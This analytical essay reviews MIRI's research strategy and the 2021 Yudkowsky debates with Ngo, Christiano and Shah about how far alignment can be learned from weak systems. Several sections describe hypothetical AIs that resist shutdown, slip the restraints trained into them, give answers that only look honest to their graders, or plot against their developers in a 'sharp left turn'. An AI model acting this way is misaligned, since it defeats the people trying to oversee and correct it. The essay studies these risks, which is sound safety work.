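Two months before the bet, Yudkowsky and Ngo discussed what it would mean for an AI to excel at mathematics. On September 5, 2021, Yudkowsky said he did not rule out a "shallow mind" that proves one theorem somewhat beyond human reach by combining a vast memory for patterns of proof with a very deep search. He thought a superhuman prover of formal theorems might be much easier to build without making it agentic, though he acknowledged that he could be wrong. On September 25 he wrote that he was "pretty fine with something proving the Riemann Hypothesis before the world ends", but he was not fine with an AI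 that designs nanomachines. The Riemann hypothesis is a statement from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, and is far harder to prove than any Olympiad problem.

AI's success at mathematics doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who had allowed for the possibility that AI would surpass people at proving theorems well before it became a mortal danger. Ngo deserves more credit because he had expected this. Soares had gone further the other way. In remarks that MIRI printed above the transcript of the question session, he wrote that good theorem-proving would be "a hair's breadth away from full AGI". AI is certainly good at proving theorems now, but we don't yet know how close that is to full AGI.

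The gold medals are harder to reconcile with what Yudkowsky said about shallow patterns. He and Ngo had agreed that a shallow system should fail on examples slightly outside its training data. The Olympiad sets new problems every year, so a system can't win gold just by recalling solutions it has seen. Perhaps a shallow system can still solve them with memory and search, but then calling a system shallow rules out much less than it seemed to in 2021. If systems descended from GPT-3 have instead learned deep patterns, Yudkowsky was wrong about where such patterns would come from, though he may still be right about their consequences.

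He expected generality to follow, and on this point the evidence favours him. Ngo had half imagined a specialist that understands mathematics and little else. Companies instead sell general-purpose models that do mathematics, write software and handle many other jobs.

### More layers, or the dial?

Whether Yudkowsky was right about "Stack More Layers" depends on how to classify the reasoning models that companies have released since 2024. Developers start with a language model that has learned to predict text. They let it write out long chains of reasoning before it answers, and use reinforcement learning to strengthen the reasoning that leads to correct results, such as a program that runs or a proof that passes a checker. They can then get better answers by letting the model write for longer or by running many attempts in parallel.

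That is a dial in the sense Yudkowsky described to Ngo. Operators can make a finished system more capable by giving it more computation, which nobody could do with GPT-3. Developers also needed something besides a bigger network to get there, so his literal claim, that more layers *alone* would not suffice, still stands, though nobody has tested it because the companies stopped relying on layers alone.

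But the systems look much less like MuZero than he expected. He had told Ngo that an AI mathematician built on something like GPT-3 would need an outer framework like AlphaZero's to direct its search. In a reasoning model, the network that predicts text also directs the search, and it does much of that search by writing sentences.

He seems to have been right to expect a dial, but largely wrong about the kind of system that would have it. He deserves limited credit for the prediction because he never said what the dial would consist of. The related safety worry does now apply to real products, though.

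### What this does to the case for theory first

The older argument did not depend on any of these forecasts. Soares and Fallenstein assumed that advanced AI was possible, that tests on weak systems were a poor guide to strong ones, and that a better understanding of agents would help. All three assumptions could be true even if every forecast about neural networks were wrong. Yudkowsky's win over Christiano is not evidence that decision theory is useful.

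The success of deep learning does affect the third point. Soares had hoped that theory would let developers put an AI's reasoning in transparent boxes. How they could use such a theory is less clear when the reasoning is inside a trained network they didn't design and can't fully read. They might still use it to decide what to train for or what to look for inside the network. But deep learning has made it harder to defend MIRI's claim that its results would help whatever the architecture, though not its claim that the problems would arise in any architecture.

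By the four-way test, MIRI's researchers repeated in 2021 their earlier view that the problems come with any capable AI, including deep learning. The emphasis had changed considerably. In 2016 Taylor treated a resemblance between AGI and machine learning as one plausible case, while in 2021 Yudkowsky said that the obvious outgrowths of modern machine learning were extremely liable to generalise to taking over the world once they got good enough at almost anything. His distinction between shallow and deep patterns gave him a reason for this that neither agenda contains. He also replaced one claim about self-improvement, saying openly that he no longer thought AI needed it to get past human level. He still expected it to follow once an AI was smart enough and out of control.

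## What experiments on existing systems can teach

If dangerous AI is likely to grow out of modern machine learning, as Yudkowsky thought by 2021, researchers can already experiment on early versions of it. In 2015 they had much less to study. In MIRI's essay on its approach, published that July, Soares called the task daunting partly because nobody had a smarter-than-human machine to work with. By 2021 some critics suspected that MIRI's researchers had never cared much for experiments.

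### What MIRI said about experiments before 2021

In 2015 Soares held that testing is essential but not sufficient, a view typical of the early texts. When a reader of the 2014 agenda argued that even a primitive prototype helps people think about safety, someone on MIRI's side agreed that a generally intelligent prototype would be immensely valuable, but replied that nobody had one and that it would be imprudent to neglect safety research until somebody did. MIRI's researchers objected to treating good test results as proof of safety, and they worked on theory partly because the most useful experiments were not yet possible.

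MIRI later ran experiments of its own. MIRI's *2018 update our new research directions* (2018) invited software engineers to join a programme that had begun the year before. According to MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019), the work included looking for new low-level foundations for optimisation, trying to find parts of cognition that can be transparent to people, and experimenting with some fairly deep alignment problems. MIRI's programmers wrote much of the software for this work in Haskell.

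The experiments were still meant to clear up confusion, and MIRI kept results private by default. Outsiders therefore knew about the experiments but not what anyone had learned from them, which helps explain why many still judged MIRI by the mathematics it had published.

### The argument of November 2021

In a rant in November 2021, Shimi accused MIRI, among other things, of contempt for experimental work. Bensinger answered that MIRI had by then spent four years mainly on such work. He added that people in the world of Yudkowsky's rocket dialogue could think it was too early to work on actual rockets without despising experiments. As he understood it, Yudkowsky objected that researchers put pressure on a network from outside, by rewarding and penalising what it does, instead of finding out what happens inside it. But Bensinger agreed that MIRI had little enthusiasm for most alignment work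 on machine learning.

Another commenter, a machine learning researcher, referred to an essay as his own post, which identifies him as Jacob Steinhardt, who wrote *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models* (2021). He accepted that MIRI did not hate experiments, but thought the real disagreement was about how much they reveal. He predicted, and was willing to bet, that for almost any experimental result, a typical person at MIRI would think it revealed less about alignment than he did, and usually so much less that the experiment wasn't worth running.

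Bensinger expected much the same, though he wasn't sure how much of this expectation came from pessimism about experiments and how much from pessimism about alignment in general. He said Yudkowsky would probably learn little from a typical experiment. If Yudkowsky could predict the result, he would already have been confident of it, and if he couldn't, he would usually have reasons to think it would not carry over to AGI.

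Steinhardt's counterexample was research on whether larger networks cope better or worse than smaller ones with inputs unlike their training data. Many people in the field would have backed each answer, and he had wrongly predicted that larger networks would do worse. He also thought the result was informative, because it showed that networks generalise more readily than he had expected. He expected the trend to reverse eventually, a change researchers could look for.

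Yudkowsky replied that neither answer would have told him anything relevant. An AGI will, more or less by definition, cope with unfamiliar problems better than current systems do, and he worried about whether its alignment would keep up. He wrote that much of the difficulty is that nothing analogous to the full problem appears until people are "just about ready to die".

He was right about this example. Evidence that networks' abilities generalise well supports half of his view and doesn't bear on the other half. But his general attitude to experiments leaves very little that could change his mind, which would be reasonable only if his predictions were very reliable. He said that GPT-3's simplicity and generality had surprised him. That is a reason to run some experiments even when the answer seems obvious or irrelevant.

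Bensinger had said that the main obstacle to AGI was a lack of ideas rather than computing power. Steinhardt also thought this got the relation between ideas and equipment backwards, because people have ideas much more easily once they can try many things quickly. He cited Francis Crick on X-ray crystallography, the technique that helped reveal the structure of DNA. He was not particularly attached to trends, and had come to think that he used to rely on them too much. In his experience, conceptual work was good for finding where problems might exist, but its accounts of what form they would take or how to solve them were usually confused.

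### The experiments Yudkowsky liked

Yudkowsky singled out some empirical work. Redwood Research, a new alignment organisation, was trying to train a system to recognise violence in text written by a language model. He hoped its researchers could push the system far enough outside its training data to see what it had learned instead of "nonviolence". He also suggested training a model to be corrigible and looking for the first tiny signs of the breakdowns he expected.

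Chris Olah worked on interpretability, finding out what the parts of a trained network do. In the question session of September 2021, Yudkowsky said Olah was exceptional because his work was on a path to anything important, but expected him to get "far too little done far too late". He predicted that when developers needed to know whether an AGI was plotting to kill them, researchers could show them only an interesting pattern in layer 47.

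In November Yudkowsky told Shah that even much better interpretability might not be enough, because developers would have stronger evidence that their system was planning to kill them and still have no way to make it stop. Shah thought developers could use what they found to improve the training. He suggested that AI assistants could label a network's parts in terms people understand, translate the network into readable code, or search for inputs that make it behave badly. Yudkowsky said he had thought of many such ideas and guessed that perhaps three out of 60 would work if anyone could test them, but he did not expect three to be enough.

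### Why ability might carry over when alignment does not

These judgements rest on a claim about generalisation. Yudkowsky expected an AI's abilities to generalise further than its alignment, and he and Shah debated this from November 6, 2021.

In an example Shah suggested, developers show an AI emails and social media posts that a user might have received, the AI drafts replies, and people mark which replies are good. Yudkowsky pointed out that developers would begin with a task like this because the AI isn't yet clever enough to do serious harm with an email or to fool the people marking its work. But answering email can't prevent a catastrophe, so someone would eventually have to use the AI for something far more powerful, such as designing microscopic machines. Nothing in its training would resemble that task, and by then the AI's way of thinking would have changed as well.

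The developers couldn't just extend the training to dangerous tasks, because the first disastrous answer might kill everyone who could mark it as bad. Even before that, people may be unable to tell good answers from bad ones, or the AI may produce no good ones to reward.

The developers have to hope that what the AI learned from easy tasks will carry over. Shah observed that it often does. For example, training a robot to drive only blue cars doesn't make it bad at driving red ones. Yudkowsky agreed that learning can carry over a long way, but said, "I expect the optimization to generalize and the corrigibility to fail."

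He expected corrigibility to fail because he thought it conflicts with effective planning. Soares gave a different reason the next day, in Shah and Yudkowsky's log. Soares argued that ordinary training constantly reinforces patterns of thought that work in many fields, because they are implicit in the problems an AI has to solve. The particular values people want an AI to pursue are not implicit in those problems, have no simple boundary, and come up much less directly in training.

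Soares's argument is easier to defend because someone can accept it while doubting that corrigibility and planning conflict. It also fits Bensinger's later point to Barnett that reality corrects an AI's false beliefs but not its wrong preferences.

### Shah's objections

Shah saw no great reason to expect training on email to work or to fail, and he did not claim it would be safe. He couldn't see where Yudkowsky's confidence came from.

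He questioned Soares's premise about values. He argued that human values appear throughout the internet text a system learns to predict, and that training on human feedback is not very far removed from those values. In his view, by the time an AI was generally intelligent, it would already have the concepts people use to judge actions. He asked whether it would be so shocking if training connected those concepts to its behaviour in the right way. He would not have predicted this of GPT-3, because he thought it lacked the relevant concepts.

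This is a good objection to the idea that values are absent from training, but it doesn't show what goals the AI will end up with. Training may make the AI honest, or it may teach it to give answers that look honest to whoever marks them.

Shah asked Yudkowsky which wrong goal an AI would pursue after training like this. Yudkowsky replied that it would be a goal that had matched the training well enough, but that he couldn't guess the details. He said that someone who knew only that evolution selects for genetic fitness could hardly have predicted what humans would want. He offered to make up "weird false specifics" if that would help. Shah declined, and granted that the lack of a good concrete story did not make the AI safe.

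Shah then proposed using AI to help people supervise AI. In one version, called debate, two copies of a network answer the same question and argue about it, and a person rewards the copy with the better answer. The questions start with theorems and simple facts and gradually become as hard as what to do next in a pivotal act. Yudkowsky asked what people would do if each copy told them that the other's plan was murderous. His main objection was that systems trained only on text would not learn to do serious engineering before a more powerful successor to MuZero ended the world.

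That was not his strongest reply, given how far systems descended from language models have come. It also meant the two men spent little time on Shah's question of what would go wrong if debate did work well enough to matter. Yudkowsky had allowed that small changes to the design might give such a system deeper abilities, but he thought it would then become dangerous in the same way as the successor to MuZero.

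### Whether people get only one try

Shah thought the phrase "on the first try" might explain much of the disagreement, because it combines two claims. He accepted the first, that people die if they build a misaligned superintelligence they can't control. He mostly rejected the second, that people can't learn much about that situation from anything they try on weaker systems.

He listed three reasons someone might believe it. Weaker systems may respond well to training only because they lack the core of general intelligence. They may be behaving well to survive until they can do as they like. Or AI may advance so quickly that nobody has time to study the last harmless version.

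Yudkowsky replied that people do learn something from early failures. His example was the Dartmouth project of the mid-1950s, whose organisers hoped to make great progress towards thinking machines in a single summer. They learned from failing that the problem was harder than they had hoped, but not how to build AGI in 1957.

This answers only part of Shah's question. If an alignment method fails on a weak system, that is a warning, but Shah also needed to know how much to conclude if it succeeds, and the Dartmouth project doesn't help with that.

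In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), Yudkowsky wrote that he would not call any of the problem's difficulties impossible for human science if people had 100 years and unlimited retries, but he expected them to have neither. Experiments on weak systems are therefore valuable to the extent that they can replace the missing retries, and he and Shah disagreed about how far they can.

### Earlier and later versions of the claim

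Parts of this argument long predate the debate with Shah. In Yudkowsky's fable about smiles, each patch fails after an upgrade, and his comparison with two barrels makes a similar point about testing.

The older texts mostly support only the conclusion that nobody can be sure of the outcome. The balls in the second barrel might be better, worse or the same, and Yudkowsky did not present the fable as the most likely outcome. By 2021 he was making a much stronger claim, predicting that alignment would fail while ability carried over.

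Soares restated the prediction in 2022 and called the moment when it comes true a "sharp left turn". He imagined a company called OpenMind that trains its AIs in games and simulations. The AIs pursue goals that people describe in English, let certain characters remove them from a game, refrain from strip-mining in *Minecraft* and answer moral questions correctly. The staff conclude that alignment was easy. Then one system begins to reason well far outside its training. The methods that made it accept shutdown stop working, although those that made it think accurately still work.

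Soares compared good reasoning to a well that many kinds of training push an AI towards. Different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think, just as counting apples and counting coins both teach arithmetic. But the AI's goal is a "free parameter", and nothing comparable pulls it towards what people want. As the AI gets better at planning, it finds more reasons to avoid shutdown and more ways round the restraints its developers trained into it. Soares did not assume that the AI would redesign itself, since humans had outstripped other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

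Soares relied heavily on a comparison with humans, who evolved to reproduce but use contraception. MIRI's revised agenda had used the same comparison. Evolution has no foresight, whereas developers can look for the problem and change the training. Soares accepted that this gives people a better chance than natural selection had, but he didn't find current proposals hopeful. Some critics expect advances in AI to require adjustments to existing alignment methods rather than suddenly make them useless. So far AI has improved fairly steadily, which favours the critics, but Soares's prediction concerns a threshold that he thought AI had not reached.

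Neither Yudkowsky nor Soares expected AI to solve this problem. Yudkowsky told Shah in 2021 that AI able to do better alignment research than people would be dangerous because the work was so powerful. In a later essay, *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Soares expected AIs to be able to help make AI more capable long before they could help align it. He also thought interpretability would probably reveal flaws in a system's design before it revealed that the system had the wrong aims.

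### What would count against the prediction

The models that Biyani and colleagues tested in 2026 mostly stopped when someone told them to. Such results do not by themselves refute Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction, which was about what happens when ability rises a long way. The tests measure how a model behaves at its present level of ability, and a model can behave well at that level but badly once it is much more capable.

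Soares tried to answer the suspicion that nothing could prove him wrong. He said in advance that he would not be reassured if language models answered moral questions as well as they answered other questions, because knowing the answer is different from acting on it. He said he might change his mind if people gained a technical understanding of intelligence, or if AI passed certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn. But he couldn't specify those levels and only hoped to recognise them. He admitted this was inconvenient, since doubters would probably go on doubting him until it was too late.

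Still, good results on weak systems can't count for nothing. Yudkowsky thought that an experiment might reveal small, early breakdowns in corrigibility. If seeing one would make his prediction more likely, failing to see one must make it at least slightly less likely. Suppose someone is 90% confident in the prediction, and thinks an experiment has a 30% chance of revealing a breakdown if the prediction is true and a 10% chance if it is false. After a breakdown, their confidence should be

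(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.1) ≈ 96%

and if there is no breakdown it should be

(0.9 × 0.7) / (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 88%

One good result would barely lower their confidence, while ten independent ones would bring it down to about 42%. But ten experiments on similar models are not independent, because if all the models are too weak for the problem to appear, they will all pass for the same reason.

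A more informative experiment would test whether a model's restraints hold up as well as its abilities when it becomes more capable. Researchers could finish the model's alignment training, then make it much more capable by training it on something else, such as mathematics and programming. They would then give it unfamiliar tasks on which it could do better by breaking its restraints, preferably without it being able to tell that it was being tested. If the restraints held up as well as the abilities over several large increases in capability, the result would cast serious doubt on the prediction. It would cast serious doubt on Shah's optimism if the restraints failed repeatedly while the abilities carried over. Ordinary product releases don't provide this comparison, because companies usually carry out new alignment training on each model.

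Even a long run of good results would leave some doubt about an AI that could defeat its developers, since nobody can safely test that case in full. But Yudkowsky and Soares made the stronger claim that failure was the likely outcome, and evidence from increasingly capable systems can make that claim less believable.

### A familiar warning and a stronger prediction

By the four-way test, MIRI's researchers repeated in 2021 their earlier view that good behaviour in tests does not show that a more capable system is safe. They did not claim in either period that experiments were useless, but their reasons for expecting little from most experiments changed. In 2015 Soares regretted that there were no advanced machines to study, whereas in 2021 Yudkowsky argued that people could learn little of importance from the machines they had. The two views are compatible if MIRI would have accepted only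 a generally intelligent system as a prototype, but critics could reasonably have expected MIRI to show more interest in GPT-3.

The claim about generalisation belongs under (c), because it goes further than the earlier one. The early texts warned that alignment might not survive a large increase in ability. Yudkowsky in 2021 and Soares in 2022 predicted that by default it would not, while the abilities would carry over. The older warning supports caution about any new system, however well its predecessors behaved. The prediction also needs the argument that training pulls an AI towards good reasoning much more strongly than towards good goals. Shah replied that text and human feedback are full of human values, which gives some reason to doubt that the difference is as large as Yudkowsky and Soares thought.

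## Whether theory was still held to come first

Someone who expects alignment to fail and expects to learn little from most experiments still has to decide what to work on. From 2014 to 2018, MIRI's researchers chose to put theory first, and they recruited mathematicians to help develop it. In September 2021, when a guest asked Yudkowsky how he would redeploy researchers, he had no research programme to suggest.

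He could have reached that view by giving up any of three claims: that people need a theory of agents, or something like it, to align advanced AI; that they can finish enough of that theory before somebody builds the AI; and that MIRI was working on the right theory. MIRI's strategy documents don't support the idea that all three were abandoned together, though critics who hear that MIRI gave up on theory may assume so.

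### From mathematics to engineering to regrouping

In MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy*, published in April 2017, senior staff reported that they now thought AGI was closer. They cited growing investment in AI and how easily AlphaGo had overtaken the best human players. On average, they still thought there was a medium-to-high probability that nobody would have built AGI by 2035. But they thought shorter timelines changed which research could be useful in time, and made it more likely that AGI would resemble the machine learning of the time.

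Soares also scored MIRI's largest result in each area, from 1 for limited progress to 5 for sizable progress:

| Area | 2015 | 2016 | Forecast for 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty, and learning about a world that contains the learner | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| How an agent can trust a smarter successor | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Error tolerance, including the shutdown problem | 1 | 1 | 1 |
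| Value specification | 1 | 2 | 1 |

He had predicted a 3 for error tolerance in both earlier years. The forecasts also reflect how many hours he expected researchers to spend on each area, so the low ones don't mean he had lost faith in the mathematics. In the same update, MIRI promised to explain why alignment might take a major research effort over several years. It described such an effort as "not too far off from sufficient", which is hopeful by the standards of 2021.

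MIRI's researchers spent some of the freed hours on the engineering programme MIRI began that year. Soares (2018) explained the programme in *2018 Update*, where he used "deconfusion" to mean research that lets people think about a subject "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". For example, a ten-year-old who learns that 8 plus infinity is still infinity may subtract infinity from both sides and conclude that 8 is 0. Mathematicians in 1700 were not much better off, but later mathematicians worked out definitions that now let a student learn in an afternoon why the subtraction fails. Soares thought "optimization" and "aiming" still lacked this clarity, and that he would struggle to explain them himself without talking nonsense.

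MIRI's older mathematical research continued beside the new engineering work, which Soares did not present as a retreat from theory. He warned that anyone who wasn't excited by logical induction probably wouldn't be excited by the new work either. The new work's attraction was speed, because MIRI could now use good engineers, where before it had known how to make progress only with a rare kind of mathematician. Soares thought it "very possible" that MIRI would resolve enough confusion in time to pass the results to whoever built AGI.

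He also left open what the results would look like. A theory of alignment might resemble interval arithmetic, in which a computer replaces 2 with, say, the range from 1.9 to 2.1 and calculates that its square lies between 3.61 and 4.41. This tells the user how large the error can be, though it doesn't speed up the calculation. Developers could then keep roughly their existing methods and use the theory to control them, although Soares suspected that systems built on principles like today's would remain too opaque to align.

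By December 2020 he had changed his mind about the programme. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) he wrote that it had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard or the underlying theory was flawed. He still had some hope in the theory, but the work was going too slowly. In its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020), MIRI told supporters that it was looking for "new angles of attack".

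The engineering programme had failed, but work on the mathematics of agents continued, and MIRI named two pieces of it as its most interesting public work of the year. One was Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, which treat the boundary between an agent and its environment as one of several ways to divide up a situation. The other was Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, a framework for reasoners whose hypotheses may all be wrong. But MIRI's leaders no longer had a main programme of their own, and they still had none when the 2021 conversations began more than eight months later.

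### The advice of September 2021

Yudkowsky told his guests that he saw no way out "through hard work alone". They could hope for what he called a miracle, some fact that contradicted his picture of the problem, and try to be ready for it. He had a few ideas, which he called stupid, that he could test in machine learning. Testing them would require fairly large projects, closed to outsiders and staffed by people he could trust. He suggested that Anthropic might let him work with five of its researchers, separate from the rest of the company. He also wished DeepMind would promote people for discoveries they never published.

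He wanted secrecy because he expected that even a miracle would take months or years of work to use, and whoever had it would run out of time if rivals could copy the earlier steps. This is sensible preparation, but alignment researchers can't work out from it what to study. When a guest pressed him on that point, he asked what other people were supposed to do when he wasn't sure what to try himself.

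His praise is better evidence on this question than his advice. He dismissed most work in the field as fake, pointless or predictable, but said that Christiano was one of the few people trying to have "real foundational ideas". He thought all of Christiano's ideas were wrong, but still said that with ten more people like him something might go right. He credited Armstrong with helping to formalise the shutdown problem. He named one of the useful ideas to come out of MIRI, Jessica Taylor's quantilization.

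The best-scoring plan may owe its score to a mistake in the scoring. Taylor's quantilizer therefore starts from the plans that people would ordinarily come up with, keeps the best-scoring fraction q of them, and chooses one of those at random. This limits the risk:

P(it picks a disastrous plan) ≤ P(an ordinary plan is disastrous) / q

If one ordinary plan in a million is disastrous and q is 1%, the quantilizer picks a disastrous plan at most once in 10,000 times. This guarantee makes the agent much less powerful, because an agent confined to plans that people might think of will rarely do anything far beyond what people can do. The guarantee is also the sort of result that the old agenda was meant to produce, a short piece of mathematics about an idealised agent that a designer might use.

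So Yudkowsky still valued theory. He probably wanted work aimed at the centre of the problem, whether theoretical or not, since he also praised Olah, who studies real networks. But when a guest asked him directly about priorities, he did not recommend decision theory, logical uncertainty or embedded agency. A missing topic proves little in most of the logs, but it matters more here because the question called for such recommendations.

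### Whether shorter timelines explain the change

After MIRI published the transcript, one reader wrote that abandoning agent foundations had seemed premature. A MIRI employee, apparently Bensinger, replied that in late 2016 or early 2017 Soares and Yudkowsky had come to expect AGI sooner. They therefore thought it would be hard to solve agent foundations by 2035, and turned to an engineering programme that might go faster. According to the reply, they still thought that progress in agent foundations was useful and that others at MIRI should continue, and they later left the engineering programme because it was also too slow. The employee, who was not a researcher, called this a simplified story.

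MIRI's April 2017 update supports this explanation. MIRI gave the same reason there, before the engineering programme had failed, so it did not invent the reason afterwards to excuse the failure. Garrabrant's group also stayed at MIRI for another seven years, though MIRI did not try to expand it in 2021 or 2022.

But the explanation is incomplete. The change in timelines was modest, and people who think there is a good chance of having 18 years don't usually give up on a line of research unless they also expect it to go slowly. In 2014 Soares and Fallenstein had expected theory to help even on short timelines. And when Soares listed possible reasons for the failure in 2020, he included a flaw in the theory. He was writing about the engineering programme, but he had described it as a new angle on the same problems, so some of that doubt applies to the theoretical work too.

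How gloomy they became is better evidence. Suppose, generously, that developers succeed if alignment turns out not to need an understanding that nobody has, or if someone reaches that understanding in time. With n for the probability that they need it and t for the probability that it then comes in time:

P(success) = (1 − n) + n × t

Someone who thinks understanding is 90% likely to be necessary (n = 0.9) and 50% likely to come in time (t = 0.5) gives developers a 55% chance of success. If t drops to 0.05, that chance drops to about 15%. If n then drops to 0.5, the chance goes back up to about 53%. So people who stop believing that theory is necessary should become more hopeful about developers who have none. Yudkowsky and Soares became much less hopeful, which is what one would expect if they still believed that understanding was necessary but no longer believed that it would come in time.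 They could also have become less hopeful because they came to think alignment was harder by every route, but that would hardly be a reason to think people could manage without understanding it.

### What a textbook from the future would contain

In *AGI Ruin* (2022) Yudkowsky returned to the textbook from a hundred years ahead that he had mentioned to Ngo. He guessed that with its help people could build an aligned superintelligence in six months, because it would contain all the simple ideas that actually work. His comparison was with a small part of a neural network, the function that each unit applies to its input. For decades most researchers used a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

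σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Training adjusts a network by passing a signal backwards through its layers, and each layer multiplies the signal by the slope of this curve, which is never more than 1/4. Unless something else makes up for it, ten layers shrink the signal to less than a millionth of its size, so the early layers barely learn. Later researchers switched to max(x, 0), which is simpler and has a slope of 1 for every positive input.

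The people who used sigmoids were missing a trick, not a whole theory like the one Beth's world lacks in the rocket dialogue. Some analysis helps to explain why the trick works, but researchers could have found it by trial and error, without a theory of intelligence. Yudkowsky allowed that trial and error could also work for alignment, given enough time and retries. On this view, theory is valuable mainly because people don't have enough of either.

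Yudkowsky's standard had changed too. Beth had insisted on a design that was thoroughly understood. In 2022 he said that he was not asking for provable alignment, that he would accept an AI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and that he was "cause-agnostic" about how anyone achieved it. He still wanted good reason to believe that the AI would not kill everyone. He thought that neither tests nor the AI's own assurances could provide that reason, so it seems it could come only from a better understanding of the system. He was less explicit in demanding theory, but he hadn't described an alternative.

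Old problems also reappear in the essay in new terms. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody knows how to use training to point an AI at particular things in the world, as opposed to its own inputs and rewards. Soares had posed the same problem in 2015 with his example of a computer meant to make diamond. Yudkowsky also imagined a civilisation that survives, in which half the people who would have gone into string theory work on alignment instead. He did not say what they would study, but his choice of would-be string theorists suggests that he did not see the work as mostly engineering.

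One hope for theory had gone by 2022. By Taylor's account, MIRI had hoped to find a simple core of good reasoning. Yudkowsky still believed in that core, but he wrote that alignment has nothing comparable. If so, finding the core would make AI easier to understand but would not make it safe.

### Stopping AI until people understand it

In September 2021 a guest suggested slowing AGI research by making the public afraid of it. Yudkowsky asked what a delay of three months or two years was for "if we all die at the end". By January 2024, delay was MIRI's main aim. Its mission and strategy update that month put policy and communications ahead of research, and called for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people (MIRI, 2024). MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) described a halt long enough "for the world to find some realistic path forward".

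MIRI gave two reasons for the change. It had become more pessimistic about finding a technical solution in time, partly because GPT-4 was better than some of its staff had expected, and politicians and the public had taken the danger more seriously than it had thought they would. Both reasons concern what can happen before AGI arrives. MIRI also wanted the halt to last until people understood these systems far better and had good grounds for confidence in that understanding. It was therefore still putting theory first, or at least understanding, but as a demand on governments instead of a research plan.

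According to a footnote, Soares and Yudkowsky thought that people should not attempt technical alignment at all at their present level of intelligence. They thought people should first enhance human intelligence, perhaps by running copies of human minds on computers, and leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. By 2024, the two men thought mathematicians were not capable of the groundwork they were meant to do for engineers in 2014.

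Lisa Thiergart, also at MIRI, disagreed. In another footnote she argued that research remained MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term, and that its experience in agent foundations could help it develop theoretical frameworks for safety standards. One reader of the update thought that perhaps ten or twenty people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions. Physicists had searched for the ether for decades before Einstein did without it, and the reader suspected that MIRI was treating the limits of its own concepts as the limits of the problem. This objection is strong, because MIRI's failures are good evidence about its own approach but much weaker evidence about how long a different one would take.

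Yudkowsky and Soares made the case for stopping to a general audience in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book is about AI built by deep learning, but Clara Collier complained in Asterisk Magazine that "nothing about the core MIRI story has changed" although the technology had. A MIRI employee, apparently Duncan Sabien, answered critics in a discussion of the fundraiser that MIRI (2025) held later that year. The employee said Yudkowsky had always thought that even a machine whose parts its makers thoroughly understood would be very hard to align, and that with deep learning the makers lack that understanding too. If that is right, a theory of agents would never have been enough by itself. The early texts are compatible with this, since they include good goals as well as reliable designs among the requirements, but readers of the rocket dialogue could easily have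 come away more hopeful.

### After the agent foundations team left

MIRI announced in June 2024 that Garrabrant's team would leave at the end of the month. It again cited time, saying that Soares and Yudkowsky had grown more pessimistic about this kind of work producing significant results "within the relevant timeframes". In August, Demski wrote more bluntly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (abramdemski, 2024) that MIRI had eliminated the team and that he had been out of a job for over a month.

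Timelines do not easily explain the decision. In the LessWrong comments on the same newsletter (MIRI 2024), one reader asked why an organisation that wanted a long halt would stop housing research that people could use the halt to finish. The reader added that even if smarter people were going to do the work later, they would presumably want as much of it as possible to start from. Bensinger replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and was open to sponsoring more, whether it would pay off with a halt or without one. He said MIRI's leaders did not have "enough aggregate hope" in agent foundations in particular to keep supporting it, though he thought it was good that the work existed.

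His answer concedes that lack of time may not have been the only problem, since a halt would have solved that. MIRI may have doubted that it would get a halt, or wanted its staff to concentrate on getting one. But "in particular" suggests that its leaders had also come to think less of this line of research than of some others.

Another commenter wanted the research to be ready for a time when AI could help finish it. AI is now so good at proving theorems that this looks much less far-fetched than it would have in 2018. But Soares wrote that year that stating the alignment problem precisely was half the work, and a theorem prover doesn't do that.

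The work has continued on a smaller scale. Several former members of the team applied for money through a new network and got relatively little. *Understanding Trust project update*, apparently by Demski, describes two papers on agents that can modify themselves. The 2024 paper treats self-modification as a special kind of action whose effects the agent knows for certain. In the 2025 paper, any action might disrupt the agent's own computation, which is closer to the position of Emmy, who is made of the same stuff as her world. The writer calls this an incremental improvement. Self-modification is the kind of problem the 2014 agenda set.

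Little of this remains at MIRI. During its 2025 fundraiser, MIRI mentioned "a small amount of in-house technical alignment research" after a much longer account of its policy work (MIRI 2025). Its governance plans for 2026 begin with working out how to halt the development of superintelligence (MIRI 2025). MIRI reported in June 2026 that its reserves had roughly tripled (*Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser*, 2026), so lack of money isn't why it neglects mathematics. In October 2026 it was updating a memo on the Chinese government's statements about AI.

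Nobody at MIRI has disowned the old programme. Sabien called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. He thought a later research push had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. He dated that push to 2020 and 2021, so it is unclear whether he meant the programme that began in 2017. This was an employee's opinion, and he did not claim that the agent foundations team's ideas had helped anyone to align an AI.

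### The verdict on each claim

By the four-way test, the practical advice belongs under (d). In 2018 Soares was hiring people for a programme that he thought might well succeed in time, and in 2021 Yudkowsky had no programme to replace it. The claim that enough of the theory could be ready before AGI also belongs under (d). Soares announced that he had changed his mind about this in December 2020, before the conversations, so the change didn't result from anything Ngo or Christiano said in them.

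In MIRI's 2014 agenda, Soares and Fallenstein wrote that theory had to come first. Yudkowsky's claim in 2021 was weaker. He still thought that everyone would die without a technical advance that nobody could yet describe, and he told Omohundro that it would take "some feat of insight I don't presently possess". But he no longer said that the advance had to be a theory of agents, and by 2022 he was willing to accept any method that worked.

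The 2021 texts mostly don't address whether MIRI had been working on the right theory, the only claim they pass over in this way. Yudkowsky praised a few of MIRI's results and called the shutdown problem unsolved, but he neither defended nor retracted the rest of the agenda. His silence on the rest doesn't fit any of the four categories. The clearest evidence of what MIRI's leaders thought came in 2024, when they let the team go.
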